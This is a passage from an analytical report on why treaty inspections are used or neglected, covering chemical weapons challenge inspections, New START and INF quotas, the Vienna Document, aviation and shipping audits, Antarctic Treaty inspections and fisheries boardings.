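Sampling is slow as well as restricted. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. Unpacking and calibrating the laboratory takes four to six hours, and results from samples collected in the last 48 hours may not be ready before the team leaves. The host may insist that the analysis cover only chemicals on the convention's control lists and their breakdown products. The OPCW used "blinding" software to hide the other results. At its strictest setting, it reported only whether the most tightly controlled chemicals were present, so the chemist could not tell whether the machine was working. It would also miss a new nerve agent that was not on the lists. Participants preferred to let the host watch an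 unblinded analysis.

British officials were more optimistic about managed access. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that trial inspections at British government sites had shown that a host could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepared carefully. The trials also showed that hiding things can make a host look guilty. In one, the person playing the requesting state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

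These trials are good evidence that a law-abiding government can admit inspectors without giving up its secrets. They are weaker evidence about guilty governments, because none of the hosts had a chemical weapons programme to hide. The workshop's summary warns that people often wrongly portray managed access as a cure-all and that it offers inspectors few if any benefits. Inspectors do have some leverage, because a host needs their agreement to use any particular managed-access technique. Their report must also assess how much access the host gave, so the Council will probably learn if a host covers up half a building.

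### Warrants and refusals in American law

A government may be willing to admit inspectors even when the site's owner is not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* gives an American company four hours to consent after notice of a challenge inspection. If the company does not consent, the bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. Inspecting a site with three unwilling owners would require three warrants. Most other countries with laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention do not require a magistrate's approval.

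The warrant requirement can conflict with the convention. A judge can issue a criminal warrant only on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. A request for a challenge inspection can fall well short of that standard, so the Justice Department could have little to show the judge. If the judge refused, the United States would still be obliged by the treaty to give access. Even a successful application would use up some of the 108 hours, and the warrant's terms could limit what the inspectors may do.

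The exception in American law that Asada described is a more serious obstacle. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, though no president has yet had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection this way.

Other states could easily pass similar laws. The convention gives the United States no special status, so it would find it hard to object if Russia or Iran gave its own president the same power. But under the general law of treaties, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so a refusal under such a law would still violate the convention, and the inspectors could report it to the Council. The main damage would be political. If many members adopted the exception, a refusal would look less like an admission of guilt, and challenge inspections would in practice depend on the suspected state's consent.

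### How far cost explains non-use

Cost does little to explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection. The requesting state does not normally pay for one, so a government that decided against requesting one in Iran or Sudan would have saved almost nothing. In Antarctica, by contrast, a state that wants to inspect must pay for its own travel.

The OPCW could also find the staff. A team of 30 that stayed for the full 192 hours would use 240 inspector days, not counting travel, preparation and the report. That is about 7% of the days its inspectors worked in 2024, and less than a third of the time they spent on non-routine missions that year. The one or two challenge inspections a year that the 2002 workshop recommended would mean fewer routine visits but would not overwhelm the organisation. The IAEA likewise pays for thousands of field visits a year but hardly ever attempts a special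 inspection.

Money is a bigger problem for the test-ban treaty. The CTBTO already relies on donations for its inspection rehearsals. If these cost $10 million or more, a real inspection lasting up to 130 days could cost considerably more. But the treaty is not in force, so cost can't explain why no test-ban inspection has taken place.

The time limits and the host's control of access probably discourage requests more than the expense does. In 2018, the United States, Britain and France had reason to fear that another inspection in Syria would report no violation. Inspectors can wait up to five days for access after notice is given, and the host can then restrict which rooms they enter and which samples they take. These limits make a finding of no violation more likely even when the accusation is true. A contingency fund would protect routine inspections from cuts, but it would not improve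 inspectors' chances of finding evidence.

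## Inspections that happen on a schedule: nuclear arms quotas and mandatory audits

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear bases despite the cost and travel. From 2011 to 2020 they used nearly every visit that New START allowed, even though those bases held the most dangerous weapons either country owned. Each government had a fixed number of inspections a year and could use them without first accusing the other of cheating or winning a vote.

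### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

These inspections grew out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the UNIDIR collection, ElBaradei called the treaty a watershed because its success showed other governments the benefits of on-site inspection. In 1963 the two countries could not agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections in each of the first three years, 15 in each of the next five and 10 in each of the last five, for a total of 185.

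Missile factories were harder to monitor. The plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in closed canisters, so satellite images could not reliably show which one was on a railway wagon. The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one factory around the clock. At Votkinsk, the Americans could stop any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, X-ray missile canisters, and have up to eight canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty also banned.

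The arrangement survived at least one serious dispute. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about how the Americans should operate their new X-ray machine, and Soviet officials sent several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the inspectors scan the canisters. The two governments settled the matter, and the inspectors stayed.

Resident inspectors don't have to request a visit, so nobody can take their arrival as a sign of suspicion. But they can watch only the factory where they live, and the post needs staff for years. New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped resident inspectors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *New START Treaty* explains that each side instead had to report within 48 hours when a missile covered by the treaty left a factory. Each missile also had its own identifying number, which inspectors could later check at a base.

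### How a New START inspection worked

New START divided each side's 18 annual inspections into two types. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. Eight were Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities. Inspectors could also use Type Two inspections to confirm that the other side had converted or destroyed weapons as it claimed.

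The previous treaty, START I, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year in four categories, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group that supported New START, argued that the new quota of ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections was equivalent, because one Type One inspection could collect data that had required two inspections under START I. This is a fair count of the information collected, but it leaves out the value of surprise. A government hiding something would face ten fewer short-notice inspections each year.

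The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice before its team arrived for a Type One inspection. Up to ten inspectors flew to one of two agreed airports in the host country on an aircraft with a standing clearance number, so neither side had to negotiate a flight permit for each visit. The inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing, and the host then had to stop moving missiles in or out of it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the host of a challenge inspection learns the site at least 12 hours before the team lands.

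At the base, the host told the inspectors how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead on its way down, and the treaty counted each one on a missile as one warhead. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened its front end so that they could count the reentry vehicles. The host could cover them to hide their design, but had to cover each one separately so that the inspectors could still count them. The two sides had agreed on the details of this managed access in advance, so they had much less to negotiate when the inspectors arrived.

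Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START negotiations, told the Senate in 2010 that such inspections would also deter cheating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* quotes him saying that each side would know the other could "uncover discrepancies" between reports and reality. The chance of finding a discrepancy depended on the scale of the cheating. Suppose one in ten of a country's deployed missiles carried more warheads than declared. Inspectors who opened ten missiles a year, chosen at random from the whole force, would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one false count. If only one missile in fifty carried extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 18%. The inspections were therefore much better at exposing large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating, although a government planning to cheat for several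 years would have faced the risk again each year.

### Why both sides used their quotas

By October 2012, about eight months into the treaty's second year, the United States had carried out 14 of its 18 inspections for the year, and Russia had carried out 12, according to the official tally in *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Both were on course to use all or nearly all of their inspections, as they had in the first year.

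Reciprocity encouraged regular inspections, because a side that let its visits lapse would have opened its own bases without seeing the other's. In February 2012, Russian and American teams began the year's first inspections at the same time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's acting arms control chief, said that when Russia announced an inspection, the United States would announce its own about a day later. Both governments also had permanent teams of trained inspectors and escorts to carry out these visits, so a minister did not have to initiate each one.

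Most importantly, a visit did not amount to an accusation, unlike a request for a challenge inspection. Russia expected 18 American inspections a year whether or not Washington had doubts, so Moscow could infer almost nothing about what American intelligence believed when a team arrived at a submarine base. The United States could send a team to a base that worried it and present the visit as an ordinary use of its quota. It would not have to reveal its sources, or explain itself if the inspectors found nothing.

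A regular quota thus removes several of the reasons given at the 2002 workshop for not requesting a chemical weapons inspection. Inspectors don't have to find a violation on the first visit, since nobody has alleged one, and a clean result is less embarrassing. Retaliating with inspections would be pointless, because the other side is already entitled to the same number of visits.

The wider record does not show whether states avoid challenge inspections because they begin with an accusation or because the weapons are too sensitive to show to outsiders. New START also helps answer this question. Long-range nuclear missiles are at least as sensitive as chemical stocks, yet the United States and Russia each let its main nuclear rival count warheads on them. Sensitivity alone therefore does not prevent inspections. However, both countries had admitted that these missiles existed, and a government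 accused of keeping an illegal stockpile would have much more to lose by allowing an inspection.

### How the inspections stopped

New START inspections first stopped because of the pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) reports none after 1 April 2020. The two sides kept exchanging notifications about their missiles and launchers, and by March 2021 they had exchanged 21,727 since the treaty began. The federation judged that these notifications, together with national technical means, had provided adequate verification in the meantime. The pause still seemed temporary, since the two governments had extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022).

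Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and inspections never resumed. When the United States tried to send a team in August, Russia refused it, complaining that Western sanctions had disrupted flights and visas for Russian inspectors and that American inspectors faced no equivalent obstacles. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) disputes this, saying that the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022 and had repeatedly told Russia so, but that Russia had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020. Travel may well have become harder for Russian officials, but Russia never announced a visit that would have shown whether its inspectors could get in.

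In January 2023 the State Department accused Russia of violating New START. Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) describes this as the first such accusation since the treaty took effect. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. A week later Russia gave formal notice and also stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but had no neutral body to appeal to. The treaty's only forum for disputes was a commission of the two parties, and Russia refused to meet there.

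The United States then withdrew its own cooperation. In March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data on its nuclear forces. In June it stopped sending most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and cancelled the standing clearance for their aircraft. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Reciprocity had encouraged both sides to use their quotas while relations were tolerable, but it also gave each side a reason to stop once the other did.

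The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep observing its limits for another year, and President Trump at first called this a good idea. But the United States never formally replied, according to a Russian official quoted in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno of the State Department argues that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense, because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Neither objection concerned how inspections had worked.

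### What monitoring remains

Each country can still watch the other with satellites and other intelligence. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said when the treaty expired that the United States could tell for itself whether Russia was breaking its promises. The U.S. State Department was more cautious in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and thought Russia may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

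The two assessments are compatible if Gottemoeller had large violations in mind. Satellites can show missile silos, submarines and construction work, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Inspections and data exchanges reduced the uncertainty about warhead numbers, but the State Department accepted that resuming them would still have left some uncertainty about Russia's exact total.

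Two older agreements cover some of the remaining risk. Under one from 1988, the United States and Russia warn each other of long-range missile launches, and under another from 1989 they announce major nuclear exercises. The United States said in 2023 that it was still sending both kinds of notice. Both agreements outlasted New START, but neither provides for inspections. Some American oversight also ended with the treaty. NTI points out that while New START was in force, the executive branch had to certify to the Senate each year that satellites and other national means were good enough to monitor Russian compliance.

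No successor to the treaty was close by the end of 2026. Just after it expired, American and Russian negotiators agreed that new talks should start quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). China declined to take part. On 19 November the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New limits would have to come before anyone could negotiate inspections to check them.

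### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document offers inspection quotas to a much larger group, the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). This politically binding agreement was adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011. Members exchange data on their armed forces every year and announce large exercises in advance. Any member may send up to four inspectors to look at military activity in part of another member's territory, on as little as 36 hours' notice.

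No state has to accept more than three of these inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Each state must also accept visits to check the data it has given about particular units, at a rate of one a year for every 60 units it reports, up to a maximum of 15. These limits protect small countries from having to host too many foreign inspectors, but they also mean that inspections run out fastest in the states that cause the most concern. Governments worried about Russia used to compete early in the year for the three inspections it had to accept. Once those were used, nobody could demand another until January, regardless of what the Russian army was doing.

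War has put inspectors at risk. In April 2014, armed separatists in Sloviansk, in eastern Ukraine, seized a German-led team that was visiting under the Vienna Document at the Ukrainian government's invitation. They held most of the team for eight days.

The quota was of little use when Russia gathered its forces around Ukraine before the invasion of February 2022. In January, Russia refused inspections Baltic governments had requested, citing the pandemic. Ukraine then used another part of the document to demand an explanation of the troop movements. Russia did not answer and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine called on 15 February. It invaded nine days later. Inspections between Russia and NATO members appear to have largely stopped since then.

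Health rules thus gave Russia an excuse to avoid inspections under the Vienna Document that it would have struggled to find without the pandemic. Many countries had restricted travel for health reasons. But a host that wants to avoid an inspection can also cite a genuine emergency, and inspectors cannot easily tell whether it is being cautious or obstructive.

### Mandatory audits in aviation and shipping

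Two United Nations agencies have made scheduled checks compulsory for nearly every country. ICAO checks aviation safety, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how governments carry out the main shipping treaties. Both began with voluntary programmes.

| | ICAO safety oversight audits | IMO member state audits |
|---|---|---|
| First voluntary checks | 1996 | 2006 |
| Compulsory since | 1999 | 2016 |
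| How they became compulsory | A resolution of ICAO's assembly, followed by an agreement with each state | Amendments to the main shipping treaties |
| How the agency selects states | At first, rounds intended to cover every member; now mainly by risk | A schedule that covers every member, originally over seven years |
| What auditors check | Laws, staff, licensing, surveillance and accident investigation | How a government regulates ships under its flag, visiting ships and its coastal waters |
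| What the agency publishes | Each state's score, and serious concerns that the state has not resolved | Lessons without states' names; the full report only if the state agrees |
| Number of audits | 181 states in the first round, from 1999 to 2004 | More than 100 by the mid-2020s |

Aviation adopted mandatory audits first because countries depend directly on one another's supervision. An airliner landing in Tokyo may have a crew, an airworthiness certificate and a maintenance record that only a foreign authority has examined. In 1992 the United States began its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities and restricted airlines from countries that failed. ICAO then started a programme with confidential results, but it assessed only states that asked. In 1998 ICAO's members agreed to compulsory audits. Many probably preferred one common audit to separate judgements by each country their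 airlines served.

An ICAO audit team works through several hundred standard questions. For example, the team might check whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors and whether it follows up on the faults they find. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. The first round of audits covered only pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. From 2005 the audits also covered air traffic services, airports and accident investigation.

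Since 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously and used visits to update their scores. It considers earlier results, the amount of air traffic and changes in a state's aviation system in choosing which states to visit. This is a sensible use of limited staff, though it brings back a little of the stigma that a fixed rota avoids, since a visit may now mean that ICAO has seen a problem. But ICAO also visits for other reasons, and no rival state has requested the visit.

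Audit results can have expensive consequences even though ICAO cannot fine anyone. Auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in the way it certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked Thai carriers from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a "significant safety concern", its most serious finding. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Under pressure from other governments and airlines' commercial interests, Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

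IMO moved more slowly than ICAO, running a voluntary scheme for ten years before the compulsory one began. Its auditors check whether a government has written its treaty duties into national law, has the staff to enforce them, and corrects failures. The state then prepares a plan to fix any shortcomings. The full report usually stays private, so a poor result puts less pressure on a government than a low ICAO score. That privacy may also have made a compulsory scheme easier to accept. The pandemic interrupted these audits too, and IMO resumed them partly remotely at first.

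### Where scheduling stops helping

When inspections are scheduled, asking for one doesn't imply an accusation, but the host can still refuse. New START's inspections depended on Russia's cooperation, and when Russia withdrew it, the United States could respond only by withdrawing its own. A party can also let scheduled inspections lapse with less attention than it would draw by refusing a challenge inspection. No inspections took place under New START from April 2020 to August 2022, and neither side had to accuse the other or admit to anything.

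Audits by an international agency have withstood political conflict somewhat better. In September 2022, a month after Russia barred American nuclear inspectors, ICAO published a significant safety concern about Russia. Russian airlines had been flying leased foreign aircraft that Russia had added to its own register without the agreement of the countries where they were already registered, so two states appeared to be responsible for the same planes. ICAO could publish this finding without sending a team to Moscow because much of the evidence was available from aircraft registers and foreign regulators. The finding did not ground Russia's domestic flights, but ICAO continued to audit other states, whereas New START had no other members to inspect.

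Scheduled visits also mostly cover what the host has already declared. American inspectors could count the warheads on a missile at a Russian base listed in the treaty, but their quota gave them no right to search an unlisted forest for a hidden launcher, so they had to rely on satellites to spot one. The Vienna Document lets inspectors choose an area instead of a listed site, but its small quotas and its exclusion of sensitive locations limit what they can find. An aviation audit has a similar gap because it tests whether the authority's system works mainly through records, interviews and a sample of site visits.

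The success of aviation and shipping audits is weak evidence that states would accept similar checks on weapons. A government that passes an ICAO audit helps its airlines win routes, and one that fails can usually hire inspectors and rewrite its rules. Auditors rarely need to see anything that would help a foreign army. A state that fails an arms inspection may have exposed a secret programme that it does not want to give up. New START is the closer precedent for an agreement between rivals. Both sides accepted frequent inspections of military secrets and used their quotas for nine years, but the arrangement did not outlast the breakdown in their relations.

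## Who pays to inspect a shared interest: Antarctica, fisheries and environmental treaties

New START gave each side a direct reason to pay for inspections, because the other side's hidden warheads could have destroyed its cities. A breach of an environmental treaty usually harms each country only a little. If a research station leaks fuel into Antarctic soil or a trawler takes too much tuna, dozens of countries share the loss and would all benefit if someone stopped it. But the state that sends inspectors pays for the trip and risks a quarrel with the state it inspects, so each government does better if another one sends them.

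Suppose an inspection trip costs $2 million and is worth $200,000 to each of 29 governments. Together they would gain $5.8 million, but none has a reason to pay for the trip alone. If one government valued the trip at $3 million, it would pay for the trip itself, and the other 28 would benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965. He predicted that large groups would provide too little of anything that benefits all their members, and that the members with the most at stake would pay more than their share. Inspections in Antarctica largely fit both predictions.

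### The right to inspect in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. Article VII lets any consultative party inspect any station at any time. The 29 consultative parties are the members that take part in the treaty's decisions, usually because they do substantial research in Antarctica. An inspecting state needs no evidence of a breach and no vote, and it has no quota. The Environmental Protocol, in force since 1998, extends these inspections to rules on waste, fuel, wildlife and environmental assessments.

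Early inspectors took care not to make a visit look like an accusation. New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. When the Americans prepared to visit Soviet stations the following year, Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded them that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. William Muntean, who led an American inspection in 2020, recounts this history in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* and describes all countries as receptive to inspections. Fear of giving offence therefore does less to explain why inspection rights go unused in Antarctica than it does for chemical weapons, so Antarctica is a good place to see how much cost matters.

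Published counts of Antarctic inspections range from about 50 to nearly 400, mainly because some people count trips and others count places inspected. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* gives more than 50 inspections between 1961 and 2015, while another published count gives 386 since 1962. In *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas*, Conde Garrido (2023) counted 60 inspection trips, which included 335 visits to stations. He left out ships, historic sites, protected areas and refuge huts, which probably account for much of the difference between 335 and 386.

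In the 2019–20 season, for example, an American team inspected five sites and an Australian team inspected six. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts these as 11 inspections, but counting by trip gives two. One voyage in 2005 by British, Peruvian and Australian inspectors covered 14 working stations, eight closed ones, five historic sites and a Russian tourist ship, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*.

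Inspectors have made sixty trips in about 60 years, or about one a year, and visited five or six stations on each. Antarctica now has roughly 70 research stations, so at that rate, if they spread their visits evenly, they would reach each one about once every 12 or 13 years.

### Who inspects, and where

A few countries carry out most Antarctic inspections. By Conde Garrido's count, the United States had inspected 100 stations by 2021, Britain 93 and Australia 46, together about 70% of the total. Six consultative parties had never carried out an inspection: Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay. They can still read the results, because inspection reports are public. Publication builds confidence in the treaty, but it also removes a reason for other governments to send their own teams.

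The countries that do inspect often have national interests of their own in doing so. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the treaty freezes their claims without cancelling them. CSIS notes that these states mostly inspect the areas they claim, where they have ships and aircraft nearby and want to know what others are doing. Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside their claims, and Britain has done so on only two of its eight trips. The United States makes no claim but runs the largest operation on the continent. In 2020 its inspectors looked at a runway Italy was building, partly because American aircraft might use it when bad weather closed their own airfield. Inspectors can also learn from other countries' laboratories and waste systems.

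These motives produce inspections that would not otherwise happen, but they also determine which stations inspectors visit. The six most visited stations are all in the South Shetland Islands, close to South America, and account for 72 of the 335 visits, including 15 to Russia's Bellingshausen station. Nobody inspected the French station Dumont d'Urville between 1995 and December 2023, when an Australian team arrived, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. No inspectors entered Russia's Molodezhnaya station between 1983 and 2020, although Australians observed it from the air in 2010.

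A list drawn up for the Antarctic Treaty's 2017 meeting named 40 facilities that nobody had inspected since the Environmental Protocol took effect in 1998. Many were small summer camps, and five were year-round stations. Australia reasonably argued that inspectors with limited resources should concentrate on large facilities that could do more damage, but that does not explain why the year-round stations had not been inspected.

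### Ships, aircraft and shared trips

South Korea's *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections* (2016), a paper for that year's treaty meeting, reports that an inspection trip takes between a week and a few months and usually needs at least three people from each participating country, as well as ships and aircraft. Inspectors often choose sites for ease of access. South Korea complained that they keep returning to similar sites and find little new, and asked whether the results justify the expense.

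Safety concerns also make inspections less of a surprise. A team that arrives unannounced in bad weather may need rescuing, so most inspectors give notice. The Americans gave about 36 hours in 2020. Inspectors seldom stay for a full day. Rodolfo Sánchez and Birgit Njåstad, two specialists in Antarctic environmental management whom Conde Garrido quotes, concluded that such short visits can give only a superficial picture. In a day, inspectors can notice leaking fuel drums, but they can't measure how a station has changed its surroundings over ten years.

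Joint inspections are the most successful response so far. Five of the 34 inspection trips before 2000 were joint, as were 11 of the 26 since then. Joint trips have visited an average of eight stations, and trips by a single country fewer than five. Some of that difference may come from which countries team up and where they go. Argentina and Chile, whose claims overlap, inspected stations together three times between 2015 and 2019.

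The 2016 meeting set up a discussion group on inspections. The group's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States, 2017) records several ideas for sharing the burden. South Africa suggested that richer parties pay for joint inspections or provide transport. Australia proposed that countries working near one another inspect together, which might help control costs. Germany suggested charging tourists a fee to fund inspections of cruise ships and popular landing sites, so that the people who cause the risk would pay for checking it. Conde Garrido found that inspectors had visited 21 tourist vessels between 2004 and 2014 but none on the next nine inspection trips.

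The group's members wanted all such arrangements to remain voluntary. Only nine of the 29 consultative parties had answered its questions, so most left even the discussion of inspections to others.

The treaty's members already have a way to share the full cost of inspections. The Environmental Protocol lets their annual meeting appoint its own observers under procedures the meeting agrees, but France pointed out in 2017 that the meeting had never used this power. Collective inspections could reach neglected stations without the most concerned country having to pay for them alone. However, the meeting decides by consensus, so any consultative party could block them. In May 2026, a proposal to give the emperor penguin special protection failed for lack of unanimity even though a large majority supported it, according to Radio Polar's *INACH participa en la 48.ª Reunión Consultiva del Tratado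 Antártico* (2026).

### What happens to the findings

Inspectors send a draft report to the country they inspected, which can reply before other governments discuss the report at the annual meeting. Any recommendations are only the inspecting country's opinion, and nobody can force a station's operator to follow them.

Some operators act on recommendations anyway. South Korea told the 2021 meeting what it had done about those for its Jang Bogo station. The 2020 American team found no breach of the rule on peaceful use at the three stations it visited, but it urged China to submit the final environmental assessment for a station under construction since 2017. China did so in October 2021. The inspection may have helped, although the protocol also required China to complete the assessment.

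Australia, Britain, South Africa and Spain told the 2017 group that they wanted a way to track progress. France and Britain favoured asking inspected states to report back after two or three years. Norway distinguished breaches of the treaty, which might need a formal procedure, from suggestions for running a station better. Argentina, Spain and the United States stressed that recommendations are not binding. An inspecting government therefore pays for a trip without knowing whether anyone will act on its report, which makes the next trip harder to justify at home.

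The treaty's members have also been slow to settle who pays for environmental damage. In 2005 they adopted an annex that would make operators liable for the cost of responding to environmental emergencies. According to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025), it was still not in force 20 years later because nine consultative parties, including the United States, China, India and Japan, had not approved it.

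### The dispute over transparency

Governments could rely less on costly inspection trips if they reported fully on their own activities, and the Antarctic Treaty requires them to give advance notice of expeditions, stations and military personnel. By 2023, only ten of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, though it later reported on its two most recent seasons. CSIS adds that hardly any country files the compulsory reports on military personnel and equipment.

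At the 2025 treaty meeting in Milan, the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea submitted a paper calling for more transparency. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) reports that the meeting and its environmental committee both added transparency to their work plans. Press, a former head of the Australian Antarctic Division, and McGee, a law professor, want faster public reporting, more inspections from the air and better access for journalists. Aerial inspection would particularly help countries without large ships.

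Officials who want closed meetings argue that outsiders would inhibit frank negotiation, but the rules require the opening session to be public. Japan made transparency a theme of the next meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026, but reportedly refused a request from Kobe University's polar law centre to observe part of the opening session. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) says hosts have usually opened only 20 or 30 minutes of ceremonial speeches. The outlet was also seeking access, so it has a stake in the dispute.

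The case for giving outsiders access is stronger when governments are reluctant to pay for inspections, because journalists and campaigners will sometimes do the checking at their own expense. A document that Russia submitted in Hiroshima said that its research vessel *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* had carried out seismic surveys between the Amundsen and Ross seas during the 2024–25 season. It presented the work as scientific research, which the Environmental Protocol allows. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) found that the ship's tracking signal had placed it in the Baltic throughout. The outlet concluded that the crew had faked the signal while prospecting for oil and gas, which the protocol prohibits. Seismic surveys for the two purposes can look much the same, so the evidence that the crew hid the ship's position is stronger than the evidence that it broke the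 ban.

Article VII would have been of limited use against this voyage. *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* explains that inspectors may board a ship without its master's consent only where it is loading or unloading cargo or people. Another country could lawfully have watched the survey from the air, but it would have had to suspect the ship was there and then pay for a flight over one of the world's most remote seas.

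### Boarding fishing vessels

Fisheries treaties give inspectors more power over ships. Under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, in force since 2001, a country that belongs to a regional fisheries body can board another member's fishing vessels on the high seas in that body's area. It can also board vessels from non-member countries that have joined the UN agreement. Inspectors may examine the licence, gear, records and catch. If they find evidence of a violation, they notify the country where the vessel is registered, known as the flag state, which has three working days to respond. The flag state can investigate itself or let the inspecting country do so.

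If a regional body fails to agree on its own boarding procedures within two years, its members can use the basic procedures in the agreement. A government that dislikes boarding therefore gains little by stalling the talks.

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages the world's largest tuna fishery, adopted its boarding and inspection procedures in December 2006. Members register their patrol ships and inspectors with the commission and can then board fishing vessels without asking the flag state each time. If a skipper refuses without good reason, the flag state must order him to cooperate and, if he still refuses, suspend the vessel's licence and call it back to port. In most years, members have reported between a few dozen and about 200 boardings, few for a fleet of several thousand registered vessels.

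The United States, Australia, New Zealand and France have carried out many of the high-seas boardings of fishing vessels in the Pacific. They already keep ships and aircraft there to patrol their own waters, rescue sailors and intercept drugs, so a boarding takes some extra fuel and a few hours of a crew's time. A country without a patrol ship in the area would have to buy one first. Many small island states depend heavily on tuna revenue, but their patrol boats are too few and too small to cover the high seas. Some put their own officers aboard American ships instead, mainly to enforce the law in their own waters. In the north-west Atlantic, Canada and the European Union do most of the boarding.

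As in Antarctica, the countries that pay for inspections also have other motives. Patrols let the United States and Australia show their presence in a region where China is gaining influence. In 2024, China registered 26 coast guard vessels with the Pacific commission to board fishing vessels. If it uses them, more of the ocean will be inspected, but its rivals may suspect it of singling out their fishermen.

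"Being singled out" remains a risk for the United States too. In August 2022 a US Coast Guard cutter tried to inspect Chinese squid boats in the eastern Pacific. Several sped away, and one turned towards the cutter, which had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Still, boarding a fishing boat usually causes less political trouble than a weapons inspection, because inspectors are accusing a skipper or a company rather than a government. The flag state can fine the owner and present itself as law-abiding.

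Patrols are rarer in colder seas further from port. Under the separate convention that protects marine life around Antarctica, countries carried out only 13 inspections at sea in 2021, according to Conde Garrido. Chile did eight, Britain four and Russia one. The rules also make it harder to share the cost, because inspectors must work from a ship belonging to the country that appointed them. When Britain took Australian and New Zealand inspectors to the Ross Sea in the 2015–16 season, only the British could carry out inspections.

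The Antarctic convention relies more on cheaper methods than on boarding vessels at sea. Every vessel in its fisheries must carry a scientific observer. Vessels report their positions by satellite, and port officials check toothfish catches at unloading. Port inspectors do not need a ship, and a vessel has to land its catch somewhere. Port checks can miss fish that a crew has transferred to another ship or thrown overboard, so some boarding at sea is still necessary.

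### How air measurements exposed new CFC-11 emissions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives no country the right to inspect another's factories. Governments report how much of these chemicals they produce and consume, and a committee of member countries deals with those that miss their targets. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation.

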